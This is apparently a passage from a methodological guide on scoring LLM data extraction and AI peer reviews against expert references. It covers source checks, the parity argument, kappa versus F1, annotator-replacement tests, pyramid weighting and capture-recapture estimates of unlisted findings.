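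Newer models still make errors of this sort. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic studies. Most faulty answers were partly right but lacked a minor detail, such as the range for an average. Some errors in the surgical data were worse because the models assigned a technique to the wrong operation, such as a patient's first surgery instead of the later one that corrected it. Every word of such an item may appear in the source, so a quick search for the technique's name would seem to confirm it.

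### Checking items against the source

The check has to establish whether a passage in the report supports the whole item, including who did what and when. For each unmatched item, the checker finds the relevant passage, records its location, and decides whether it supports the item fully, supports part of it, contradicts it or doesn't address it. Items from both lists should be checked the same way, in mixed order and with their source hidden. Otherwise the checker may excuse an error in the expert's list that would count as an invention in the model's. If the checker finds no passage, a second person should look too, because showing that something is absent from a long report requires searching all of it.

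Matched items also need at least a sample check, because two matching items can both be wrong. In the derailment example, the figure of 14 out of 15 is correct only if the ten items that the model shares with A or B are actually in the report.

Evaluators can easily overlook the source paper when they judge extracted values. Li and colleagues labelled a value as hallucinated if it was "not present or justifiable in the original text", but they gave the model that assigned the labels only the extracted value and the reference value. Two people checked 900 of its labels and agreed with 96% of them, but they too compared the values with the reference. One of the errors was a set of separate bone-density values where the reference had a combined mean. The separate values may well have been in the paper, in which case the extraction model did not invent them.

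The pathologists who tested the extraction for *Ovarian Stainology*, a database of how ovarian tumours react to laboratory stains, checked the model's output against the source. For 76 abstracts and 57 tables or similar figures, they asked separately whether everything the model had extracted was exactly what the source said and whether it had extracted everything relevant. One wrong value was enough to fail an abstract on both counts, because a single error in the database could mislead someone making a diagnosis. This method needs no expert list, but it does need rules about extra material. The pathologists did not count exact duplicates or correct data on other kinds of tumour as errors.

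Even with the source open, checkers can't always give a clear yes or no. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* tested models on synthetic breast-cancer reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a field that should have been blank in 21 of 864 cases. Typically, a vague phrase in the report hinted at a value without stating it. Similarly, an inquiry's report might say that the operator "was aware of concerns about the track", and the model might turn this into "The operator knew about the crack." Two careful checkers could disagree about that item, so it is better to give them an "unclear" option and report how often they use it than to make them guess.

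The source can also be wrong. If the inquiry got the date of the last inspection wrong, the source will fully support a model's answer that repeats the error and give no support to an expert's correction from memory.

The main limit of the check is that it shows whether the report supports an item, not whether the item matters. A model that copied out the whole report would score 100% on source support. Somebody still has to judge which of the supported items matter, and that is harder to agree on. Koevorden and colleagues' six experts all worked from the same records but varied widely in how serious they thought the errors were. In the derailment example, the report supports four items that neither expert listed, and source support is 93% whether or not those items matter. If they are all like the 19 days of hearings, the experts were right to leave them out, but if one of them is the faulty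 batch of rail, the model has found something that could prevent another accident.

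## Agreement between experts as a yardstick

A coverage of 60% sounds mediocre beside a perfect score, but human experts don't get perfect scores either. Expert B read the same inquiry report as expert A and listed only five of A's 10 items. Next to B's 50%, the model's 60% looks good. Many evaluations make this comparison, and the argument they build on it, which could be called the *parity argument*, goes like this:

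1. Two experts who analyse the same source overlap at some rate.
2. The model's extraction overlaps with an expert's analysis at that rate or a higher one.
3. An analysis that overlaps with an expert's as much as a second expert's does is as good as the second expert's.
4. So the model does as well as another expert.

Evaluators can measure whether the first two premises hold. The third often goes unstated, and it is the weakest.

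The model's list is longer than either expert's, which can raise its coverage. To account for this, the last column below gives the model's expected coverage if an evaluator randomly cut its list to the length of the other expert's.

| Reference | Other expert's coverage | Model's coverage | Model's coverage at the other expert's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's list | 5/10 = 50% | 6/10 = 60% | 48% |
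| B's list | 5/12 = 42% | 8/12 = 67% | 44% |

With its full list, the model scores 10 and 25 points higher than the other expert. After the cut, the two are about level. Which comparison is fairer depends on the reader, because the extra items add work for someone who has to check every one but may not bother someone who mainly wants to miss nothing.

### Evidence from peer review

The best-known evidence for parity is Liang and colleagues' study of GPT-4's paper reviews, released in 2023 and published in the journal NEJM AI in 2024. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later studies still build on the method. The study covered 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature*-family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 read the first 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each paper and wrote a review. That is more than an average ICLR paper contains but only about half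 of an average *Nature*-family paper.

GPT-4 then extracted a list of criticisms from every review, human or machine. Given two lists for the same paper, it paired matching criticisms and rated each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. Its matching was too lenient, so Liang and colleagues kept only pairs rated 7 or higher. When they checked a sample by hand, the matching had an F1 of 82%. The table shows the share of the first reviewer's criticisms that the second also made.

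| Papers | GPT-4 and a human reviewer | Two human reviewers | GPT-4 and a reviewer of a different paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* family | 30.85% | 28.58% | 0.43% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 35.25% | 3.91% |

So the first two premises held, and the shuffled control in the last column largely rules out generic matches.

The human rate varied with the quality of the papers. Two human reviewers overlapped by 23.54% on ICLR papers accepted for oral presentation and by 43.80% on rejected papers. GPT-4's overlap with a reviewer also rose, from 30.63% to 47.09%. (The abstract gives 43.80% as GPT-4's figure for rejected papers, apparently by mistake.) Weak papers probably have more obvious flaws. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the human rate from one set of documents applies to another.

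In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 50 ICLR submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers. To get a human baseline, they held out one reviewer at a time and measured the share of the other reviewers' concerns that this person had also raised. On ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of the human concerns, compared with 27% for a held-out reviewer. On the *Nature Communications* papers, the figures were 33% and 14%.

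GPT-5's median review contained 36 concerns, compared with 11 in the median human review. Its large apparent lead largely disappeared when Fichtl and colleagues limited every review to the number of weaknesses that an average human had raised. They averaged over all possible selections of that size, which understates GPT-5's performance a little, because it would presumably have chosen better than at random if asked for its 11 most important concerns.

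Without a human baseline, even a very high figure is hard to interpret. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. As a baseline for the numerical ratings, they report a Krippendorff's alpha among human reviewers of 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. GPT-5's agreement with the human panels was 0.36 and 0.26, respectively. They also report that the models covered between 70% and 93% of the weaknesses in the human reviews, with GPT-5 covering the most, but they give no figure for a second human.

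The 93% reported by Żurawicki and colleagues can't be compared with human figures from other studies. Fichtl and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-5 on ICLR papers from a year later and got 52%. The two studies used different papers, prompts and judges. Żurawicki and colleagues used a fairly small model, Gemma 3 12B, to decide what counted as covered. If that judge was lenient, a second human reviewer might also have scored far above 27%.

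Some comparisons between models and humans use ratings rather than overlap. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR submissions, divided equally among accepted talks, accepted posters and rejected papers. All three models rated the accepted papers higher than the rejected ones, but only the human reviewers rated the talks higher than the posters. The humans had an advantage, because the conference bases its decisions partly on their ratings.

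Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also sorted the criticisms into 14 themes. Missing comparisons with existing methods came up more often in the models' criticisms, and computing costs more often in the humans'. Such a difference in emphasis could easily exist even when the number of matches is equal.

### Ratings and critiques at The Unjournal

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same papers and instructions as the human evaluators and compared its evaluations with theirs for 45 papers. Each evaluator rated a paper's overall quality as a percentile from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the average human rating was 0.517, compared with 0.432 between two individual humans.

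These two numbers aren't comparable, because averaging cancels some of the individual raters' quirks, and an average is therefore easier to agree with than a person. If *k* people rated each paper and the correlation between two of them is *h*, the usual correction is

correlation with one rater = correlation with the average × √((1 + (*k* − 1) × *h*) / *k*)

With 1.9 raters per paper and an *h* of 0.432, the square root is about 0.855. Multiplying 0.517 by this gives roughly 0.44, and Klotzbücher and colleagues report 0.444. With their figure, the model's lead over a second human shrinks from 0.085 to 0.012.

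The sample is also too small to establish parity. The 95% interval for the human correlation runs from 0.13 to 0.66, and a plot in the same paper, which seems to count the pairs of evaluators differently, gives 0.38 instead of 0.432. The result also depends on the measure. Pearson's correlation, which uses the ratings themselves and not just their order, was 0.565 between two humans but only 0.342 for the model, even though the model had the advantage of being compared with an average. GPT-5 Pro tended to pull very high and very low ratings toward the middle, which may explain part of the gap. It seems to have ordered the papers about as well as a second evaluator would, but its ratings were less useful.

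The study also compares written critiques. Its online supplement, *Results*, uses a reference list of the most important human criticisms, which The Unjournal's managers compiled from the evaluators' reports. GPT-5.2 Pro listed each paper's key issues and also judged how well they matched the human ones. A human issue counts as covered if GPT-5.2 Pro rated its match quality at 30% or higher, which is a generous threshold. A stricter version averages the match quality over all the human issues and scores the unmatched ones as zero.

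Coverage and precision varied widely. The model raised nearly all the listed concerns on some papers and missed important ones on others. The supplement calls these results preliminary, pending human checks, and warns that low precision doesn't necessarily mean the model's criticisms were irrelevant. An evaluator may well have raised the same issue, and the managers may have left it off the list because it wasn't a priority.

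Testing parity on the critiques would require measuring how much of the curated list a single evaluator had raised. The managers built that list from the evaluators' own reports, so each evaluator would be compared partly with their own words. To avoid this, the managers would first have to rebuild the list without that evaluator's report.

### Does matching an expert make the model as good as one?

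Suppose two experts each list 10 findings. Four obvious findings appear in both lists, and the other six on each list do not appear on the other. Each expert's list therefore includes 40% of the other's. A model lists only the four obvious findings.

| Measure | Model and either expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4/4 = 100% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Coverage | 4/10 = 40% | 4/10 = 40% |
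| F1 | 8/14 = 57% | 8/20 = 40% |

The model matched the second expert on coverage and scored higher on the other two measures, but it found only what a hurried reader would also have found. A client who already has the first expert's list would gain six findings from the second expert and none from the model.

Liang and colleagues' length control might detect this. It would cut the first expert's list to its first four items. The overlap between the experts would then also rise to 100% if experts start with the obvious points, but would stay near 40% if those points are scattered through the list.

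GPT-4 was more likely to raise a point if several human reviewers had made it. In the *Nature*-family papers, it raised 11% of the comments that one reviewer had made, 21% of those that two had made and 32% of those that three or more had made. Another human would surely also be more likely to raise a point that three colleagues had raised, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 found only the obvious. But its overlap with reviewers is a weaker measure of how well it finds the remarks only one specialist would make, which are often why an editor asks for a second specialist.

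A model can also reach parity with experts while missing things that both experts found. In *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature*, Sturm, Berg and colleagues (2026) had two people and GPT-4o decide whether each of 199 abstracts mentioned a relevant cohort (a group of people that researchers study). The number of abstracts each flagged can be calculated from the published scores.

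| Pair | Abstracts flagged by each | Flagged by both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and rater 2 | 30 and 45 | 26 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4o and rater 1 | 26 and 30 | 23 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o and rater 2 | 26 and 45 | 23 | 0.648 |

Sturm and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was within the range of human agreement. It had 23 flagged abstracts in common with each rater, so its F1 against the two raters differed only because rater 2 flagged more abstracts. But it missed six of the 26 abstracts that both raters had flagged, and those misses are the hardest to justify. They say that most of the misses were studies at the edge of the topic, such as studies of adults, where the raters tended to include any named cohort and GPT-4o followed the instructions more closely. This is a reasonable defence of GPT-4o, but the evidence for it comes from reading the abstracts, not from the F1.

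They also report an F1 of 0.870 against a stricter reference that excludes the 23 abstracts on which the raters disagreed. Excluding these abstracts removes the hard cases for the model and leaves no human score to compare with the F1, because the two raters agree perfectly on the remaining abstracts.

Kim and colleagues' data test the third premise more directly. Their 45 scientists rated individual criticisms from human and AI reviews for correctness, significance and evidence. If overlap were a good sign of quality, the AI criticisms that a human had also made should have been clearly better than the rest. The scientists judged 84.4% of them correct, compared with 81.8% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the correct AI criticisms, they rated 63.5% of those a human had also made as highly significant, compared with 57.6% of the others. A match with a human is therefore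 weak evidence that a criticism matters and almost no evidence that it is right.

Reviewers with similar overlap also differed in quality. An AI reviewer covered about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as another human did, but the scientists' ratings of the AI and human reviewers differed more than their overlap did.

| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated correct, highly significant and well supported |
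|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were good in every respect. The overlap figures don't show either of these differences. The parity argument's conclusion is also ambiguous, because "another expert" could mean the best reviewer or the worst, who are 12 points apart in the last column of the table.

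### Importance, shared blind spots and low agreement

A model could reach parity by matching an expert's minor points and missing the main ones, so it helps to measure parity on the important items separately. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 covered 46% of the concerns that a judge model classed as essential, 34% of those it classed as recommended and 12% of the minor ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, an average AI reviewer covered 36% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated highly in every respect, compared with 27% of all human criticisms. This is good evidence that the models weren't matching only minor points. Showing parity on the important items would require the same breakdown for a second human, who might also do better on the essential concerns.

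Overlap also can't show what all the experts missed. If A and B are both track engineers who never think about staffing, a model loses precision for raising it and isn't penalized for ignoring it. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 commented on a paper's implications about seven times as often as human reviewers did, and on its novelty about 11 times less often. An author with only GPT-4's review would have heard little about novelty, even though GPT-4 overlapped with human reviewers about as much as they overlapped with each other.

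Models share blind spots with one another too, which matters when they replace more than one expert. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism of a paper with criticisms from other reviewers of the same paper. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of pairs from two humans. Some of that gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, and shorter lists have a higher match rate for the same overlap. Two identical lists of four items match in one pair out of four, while two identical lists of nine match in one out of nine. After allowing for this, the AI reviewers repeated each other perhaps three times as much as the humans did.

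An AI reviewer and a human made the same point in about 5% of pairs, so replacing one reviewer in a panel of three with an AI would reduce variety only slightly. The three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. Replacing all three experts with models may therefore give worse results, even if one model does as well as another expert.

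When experts hardly agree with each other, a model can easily match their level of agreement. The Unjournal's evaluators also rated each paper on open science, such as whether it shared its data, and the rank correlation between two humans was −0.03. GPT-5 Pro's correlation with the human average was higher, at 0.125, but random numbers would have done about as well as the humans. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A model could disagree with a committee that often and still do as well as a second committee.

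For lists, a good reply is that low overlap between two experts may mean only that the source contains many valid points and each expert chose some of them. The 28.58% overlap between *Nature*-family reviewers is low, but it is far above the 0.43% that GPT-4 scored against reviews of other papers, so the reviewers were clearly responding to the paper, and matching their rate takes some skill. This reply supports the second premise but undermines the third, because if both reviewers can be right while sharing only a quarter of their points, their overlap doesn't measure how good either of them is.

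### Why kappa and alpha suit open lists badly

Researchers usually report agreement between people as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is calculated from observed agreement, which includes the cases where both people said no. *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease* reports kappa as well as F1 for experts who marked short bursts of brain activity, which is possible because a recording has a known number of samples. An open list has no known total of possible items, so we can't count the ones that both people left out and can't calculate kappa.

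A and B share five findings, A has five others, and B has seven others. Their kappa depends entirely on how many more findings we assume they both considered and left out.

| Findings that neither listed | Possible findings in total | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 45% | −0.08 |
| 13 | 30 | 60% | 0.14 |
| 83 | 100 | 88% | 0.39 |
| 983 | 1,000 | 99% | 0.45 |

The same two lists thus agree slightly less than chance would predict, or moderately well. F1 needs no such guess, and for A and B it is 10/22, or 0.45. It is no coincidence that the last kappa has the same value. If *a* is the number of shared items, *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one expert listed, and *d* is the number that neither listed, then

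kappa = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*))

When *d* is very large, only the terms that contain it matter, so it cancels out and leaves 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is F1. George Hripcsak and Adam Rothschild made this argument in 2005 and suggested reporting the average F1 between pairs of experts when the number of negative cases is unknown.

One should not compare one person's kappa with another's F1, though. *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients from free-text clinical reports* describes software that looks for earlier cancers in medical records. To decide whether the software performed as well as a human, the study compared its F1 with the average kappa between human annotators. Kappa can never exceed F1 on the same data, so this comparison favours the software. If there were really 30 possible findings, A and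 B would have a kappa of 0.14. A model that agreed with them as well as they agree with each other would have an F1 of 0.45, and would appear three times as good.

Kappa can mislead even when the number of negatives is known, if one answer is much more common than the other. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists separately judged whether each of 908 criticisms was correct. They agreed on 85.8%, but their kappa was only 0.28. These figures imply that each called about 89% of the criticisms correct. Two people who did that at random would agree 80% of the time. Kappa measures only agreement beyond that level, so a few disagreements lower it sharply. Alpha behaves similarly, which may be why the experts in the virus and breast cancer study had an alpha of only 0.34 on the criteria for microbial causes of cancer despite 92% consensus.

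Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one answer dominates and gives 0.82 for the same judgements. This higher value does not show that kappa is broken, because the scientists agreed well about which criticisms were correct but badly about which were not. If both called a criticism incorrect equally often, then when one did so, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Reporting agreement on the "yes" and "no" answers separately would show this difference, which no single number can express.

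### The alternative annotator test

The studies of peer review mostly compare two averages and call them similar. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a stricter procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. It requires at least three people and the model to work on the same sample, typically 50 to 100 items, where each item is a whole task, such as a document to label.

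1. Leave out one person. For each document, compare how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of documents on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. This allowance reflects the cost of human work, and the paper uses 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
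4. Do the same for every other person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model agrees better with the other experts on 40 of 100 documents, the expert agrees better on 40, and they tie on 20. Ties count for both, so each has a share of 60%. The model wins with an allowance of 0.2, where the *p*-value is about 0.014 before the correction, but not with an allowance of 0.1, where it is about 0.13. The result therefore depends heavily on the allowance. At 0.2, a model that did worse than the expert on half of the documents and better on only 35% would still win if the sample were large enough.

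Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but success depended heavily on the question. When rating photographs of skin lesions, for instance, the models passed the test for colour but did poorly on shape.

The paper also proves that an annotator would get a perfect score on questions with fixed answers by always giving the majority's answer. That is sensible for labels, where the majority is usually the best guess at the truth. For open lists, it again favours the model with the four obvious findings. One could apply the test to lists by measuring agreement with F1, but it would then favour a list of what most experts found and count an expert's own discoveries against them.

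The test partly addresses the concern about low agreement. When experts disagree a lot, the comparisons become noisy, which makes the test harder to pass because the burden of proof is on the model. But this protection weakens as the sample grows. If the experts were all guessing, a model that also guessed would do as well as they did, and with enough documents the allowance would be enough for it to pass.

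Omar, Dror and colleagues therefore recommend using a successor from November 2026, *AltRA-Test*, only where human agreement, measured by alpha, is at least 0.2. Their test also drops the requirement that the same people label everything, which 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with, say, three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates alpha. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. If human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha with the model's labels included may fall by at most 0.06.

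Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, which passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that the model will pass on another.

In an evaluation of extraction, both tests are best suited to checking the LLM judge. Several people can label whether the same pairs of items match, or whether the same items are supported by the source, and the tests can then show whether the judge could replace one of them. The sample should include many likely matches. Otherwise, nearly every label will be "no" and alpha will have the problem described above.

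## Changing the reference and combining several

Using expert B's list as the reference instead of A's raises the model's coverage from 60% to 67% and its precision from 40% to 53%. An evaluator who happened to hire B would therefore report higher scores for the same model.

The Italian tax-court study, *From Judgments to Issues* (July 2026), gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It used DeepSeek V3, a cheap general-purpose model, to list the legal issues in about 330,000 judgments, and two experts with doctorates in tax law checked a random sample of 50. Both experts independently annotated 20 of these, and each annotated another 15 alone. In the 20 shared judgments, expert 1 found 47 issues, expert 2 found 37 and the model found 30. The brackets below contain 95% bootstrap intervals.

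| Comparison | Issues in common | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model against expert 1 | 28 | 59.6% (42.0–84.8) | 93.3% | 72.7% |
| Model against expert 2 | 28 | 75.7% (55.8–100) | 93.3% | 83.6% |
| Expert 2 against expert 1 | 37 | 78.7% (65.6–95.7) | 100% | 88.1% (79.2–97.8) |

The experts agreed on which of the model's issues were in the judgments, so the same 28 issues match in both comparisons. The 16-point gap in coverage comes entirely from the different lengths of the experts' lists. Expert 1 listed all 37 of expert 2's issues and 10 more, none of which the model listed.

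The intervals are wide because a few long judgments strongly affect the pooled scores. When the researchers averaged coverage over judgments instead of pooling the issues, the model scored 82.7% against expert 1 and 90.0% against expert 2, a gap of only seven points. The published counts also imply that, in judgments that only one expert read, the model found 23 of expert 1's 26 issues and 23 of expert 2's 25, or about 90% for each. If the experts had shared a different 20 judgments, the choice of expert might have made little difference to the score.

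The model's low coverage was partly by design. The prompt asked for the main issues, "typically one or two", and the Italian prompt for shorter judgments was stricter ("una o massimo due", one or at most two). The experts had no such limit and listed every question that the judge had explicitly decided by interpreting or applying a legal source, with enough reasoning to fill in the study's form. The model averaged 1.5 issues per shared judgment, against 2.35 and 1.85 for the experts. If the 10 issues that only expert 1 listed were minor, the prompt called for omitting them.

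An F1 of 88.1% between experts is high for an open list, and the two experts prepared for the task by writing their guidelines together, using 20 other judgments. They read the first 10 of these alongside the model's output, which may have shifted their idea of what counts as an issue towards that output. The guidelines also required them to count as missed only the smallest number of extra issues needed to cover the rest of the judgment, which probably favoured the model whenever it had merged two issues into one.

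The experts agreed even more closely on which laws and precedents the judge had relied on for each issue, with an F1 of 97.1%. The model's coverage of these was 77.6% against one expert and 75.4% against the other. When experts agree this closely, it makes little difference which of them supplies the reference.

### Union and intersection

An evaluator can combine A's and B's lists instead of choosing between them. The *union* contains every item that at least one expert listed (17 here), and the *intersection* contains only the items that both listed (five here).

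| Reference | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A's list | 6/10 = 60% | 6/15 = 40% |
| B's list | 8/12 = 67% | 8/15 = 53% |
| Average of the two scores | 63% | 47% |
| Union | 10/17 = 59% | 10/15 = 67% |
| Intersection | 4/5 = 80% | 4/15 = 27% |

Adding an expert to the union can only raise precision or leave it unchanged, because every item already in the reference stays there. Adding one to the intersection can only lower precision or leave it unchanged. The model's 27% precision against the intersection is close to useless, because six of the findings counted as errors were each listed by A or B.

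Coverage can rise or fall when references are combined. Here it is lower against the union than against either expert, because the model found four of the five items that both experts listed (80%) but only six of the 12 that just one of them listed (50%). These two figures are more informative than the combined 59%. The corresponding figures for the 20 shared tax judgments are 76% and zero.

Evaluators can also mix the two rules. Achterberg and colleagues did this in *OpenExtract*, taking matches from the union but omissions only from the intersection. For the three derailment lists, this rule gives the model 10 matches and one omission, so its coverage is 10 of 11, or 91%, which is 32 points higher than with the union alone.

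Across all 50 tax judgments, the model covered 75.5% of the issues in the union (74 of 98) and 84.1% of those in the intersection (74 of 88), with a precision of 94.9% in both cases. The nine-point gap understates the effect of this choice because 30 of the judgments had a single annotator, whose list is both the union and the intersection. In the 20 judgments that both experts annotated, expert 1's list is the union and expert 2's is the intersection, so the gap is the 16 points in the first table.

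The two rules' results differ more as the number of references grows. Van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of the BBC report on Pim Fortuyn's killing. The summaries contained 256 different factoids, but only three appeared in all of them, and together they mean "Fortuyn was murdered." Each summary therefore covers 100% of the intersection but at most about 21% of the union, since the longest had 55 factoids.

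A union also keeps every writer's mistakes. Of the 256 factoids, 87 were not in the BBC report. Some of these were true, such as the claim that the suspect had made no statement, but others were false, such as the claim that the police had arrested him at the scene. Most of the writers were students working in a second language, and experts would presumably do better. Even so, it makes sense to check each item against the source before adding it to a union.

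With many references, an evaluator can set a threshold between the two extremes. Nineteen of the factoids appeared in at least half of the summaries, and 45 appeared in at least 30%. Van Halteren and Teufel used the 45 to write a consensus summary of 104 words, close to the length they had asked for. With only two experts, an intermediate threshold is impossible, because an item can only be in one list or in both.

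### Weighting items by the number of experts

Nenkova and Passonneau's *pyramid* method keeps every item and weights it by the number of references that contain it. The name comes from the shape that usually results, with a few items at the top that everyone listed and many at the bottom that only one person listed. Nenkova and colleagues call this number an "empirical importance weight".

In the derailment example, the five items that both experts listed have a weight of 2, the other 12 have a weight of 1, and anything else has a weight of 0. The model earns 8 points for the four heavier items that it found and 6 points for the lighter ones, a total of 14. The score compares this with the most points that a list of a certain length could earn:

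pyramid score = weight of the items in the extraction / highest possible weight for a list of the chosen length

If the best possible list is the same length as the model's, 15 items, it contains all five heavier items and 10 lighter ones, for 20 points. The model's 14 points then give it a score of 70%. If the best possible list is instead 11 items long, the average length of the experts' lists, it earns 16 points and the model scores 87.5%.

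The version that uses the model's own length behaves like precision. The five items that neither expert listed add no points, but they increase the denominator. Leaving them out would raise the score to 14 of 15, or 93%, even though the report supports four of the five. The version that uses the experts' length behaves like coverage. Leaving the five items out wouldn't change this score, and a long enough list can score over 100%. A model that listed all 17 of the experts' items would get 22 points out of 16.

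An expert whose list went into the pyramid cannot be fairly compared with the model. When there are only two references, each list contains every item of weight 2 and none of weight 0, so it automatically scores 100% for its length, whatever its quality. A's list earns 15 points, the maximum for 10 items, and B's earns 17, the maximum for 12. Comparing the model with a human by pyramid score requires at least one more expert who did not contribute to the pyramid.

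### Does frequency measure importance?

Ranking factoids by frequency gives a sensible order for the Fortuyn report. The factoids in at least 90% of the summaries amount to "Fortuyn, a politician, was shot dead." Those in at least 75% add that this happened before an election, that he had received threats and that the police had arrested a suspect. Van Halteren and Teufel also looked for groups of writers who had chosen similar content, and found only a few small ones. If the writers had formed two large groups with different interests, a frequency count would have combined their rankings into one that suited neither.

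But frequency also depends on how vague an item is. Of the 50 summaries, 26 described Fortuyn as outspoken about immigration, 23 as against it and nine as wanting to close the borders to immigrants. Each statement implies the one before, so the vaguest must have the highest count. In an inquiry, "Track maintenance was poor" would likewise get more weight than "The operator skipped four monthly inspections", because everyone who reported the skipped inspections would also count as having reported poor maintenance. The operator's managers would learn far more from the specific finding.

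The length of the list the experts had to write also matters. In *ARTEMIS* (Jha, Bi and colleagues, 2020), people summarised documents in stages, picking sentences from each paragraph, then from those picks for each section, and so on up to the whole document. In one example, all five judges picked a sentence about the size of Microsoft's IT operation for its paragraph, but only two kept it in the document summary. Four kept a sentence about the software that was the document's main subject. Weighting the first sentence by its paragraph votes would have given it the highest possible weight.

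The more serious objection for an expert's analysis is that a frequent finding may just be easy to notice. In Kim and colleagues' study of peer reviews, scientists rated AI criticisms as only slightly more significant when a human reviewer had also made them. Suppose A once worked for the manufacturer and so was the only expert to notice that rail from the same faulty batch is still in use elsewhere. The pyramid gives this finding half the weight of a remark about late ambulances that both experts listed.

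The weights don't show whether B considered and rejected an item or never noticed it, but evaluators can ask. Jha and colleagues describe an older method called *relative utility*, in which judges score every sentence of a document from 0 to 10. Scoring a whole inquiry report would take far too long, but the three derailment lists contain only 22 different items. Once A and B have finished their own lists, each could rate all 22 without knowing who had listed them. B might well give the faulty batch a 10. Both experts have already read the report, which is the slow part, so the ratings would take little extra time.

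### How the pool of items grows

A's list has 10 items. Adding B's makes 17, and adding the model's makes 22. A fourth reader would probably add a few more, and it is not clear when the list would stop growing. In van Halteren and Teufel's collection, individual summaries had between 32 and 55 factoids, and the total was still growing steadily at 40 summaries, where their plot ended. According to Jha and colleagues, Nenkova and Passonneau saw the same growth in their content units.

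Some of this growth comes from new summaries splitting old factoids, which raises the count without adding information. The pool would grow more slowly if items had a fixed size. Coverage of a union will still generally fall as more people contribute to it, so 59% coverage against two experts may be a better result than 65% against one. A study that scores a model against a union should always state how many experts contributed to it.

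### Estimating what nobody listed

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of a second catch have marks. This is called *capture-recapture*, and the same arithmetic gives an estimate of how many findings are in the inquiry's report, including those that nobody listed. B listed five of A's 10 findings, which suggests that B notices about half of what there is to notice. B listed 12 findings, so there should be about 24 altogether:

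estimated total = A's items × B's items / shared items = 10 × 12 / 5 = 24

The experts listed 17 findings between them, which leaves seven that both missed. The four supported items that only the model listed could be among those seven. If so, the model found 14 of 24, or 58%.

An estimate based on five shared items is very rough. It would fall to 20 if the judge had missed one match, and rise to 30 if one of the five matches was a mistake. Chapman's version of the formula, which biologists use for small samples, gives about 23, with a 95% interval that reaches up to about 32.

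A larger problem is that the formula requires independence, meaning that B is no more likely to list a finding because A listed it. Experts rarely meet this condition, because some findings are obvious to everyone. Suppose that any expert would have listed four of the five shared findings, such as the cause of the derailment. Those four are not evidence of how thoroughly B searched the rest of the report. Without them, A has six findings, B has eight and they share one, so the estimate is 6 × 8 / 1 = 48. Adding back the four obvious findings gives 52, more than twice the original estimate from the same lists. The model's 14 findings would then be 27% of the estimated total instead of 58%.

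A third expert's list would do little to show whether the total is 24 or 52. If it had 11 items, we would expect about three of them to be new with a total of 24 and about five with a total of 52, and a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

The estimate can also be too high. If A wrote mostly about track and B mostly about staffing, their lists would share little even if each had found nearly everything in their own field. Items that are not in the report also raise the estimate, because they lengthen a list without adding matches. But two experts with similar training who read the same report for the same purpose will mostly notice the same obvious points, so it is better to treat 24 as a minimum than as a best guess.

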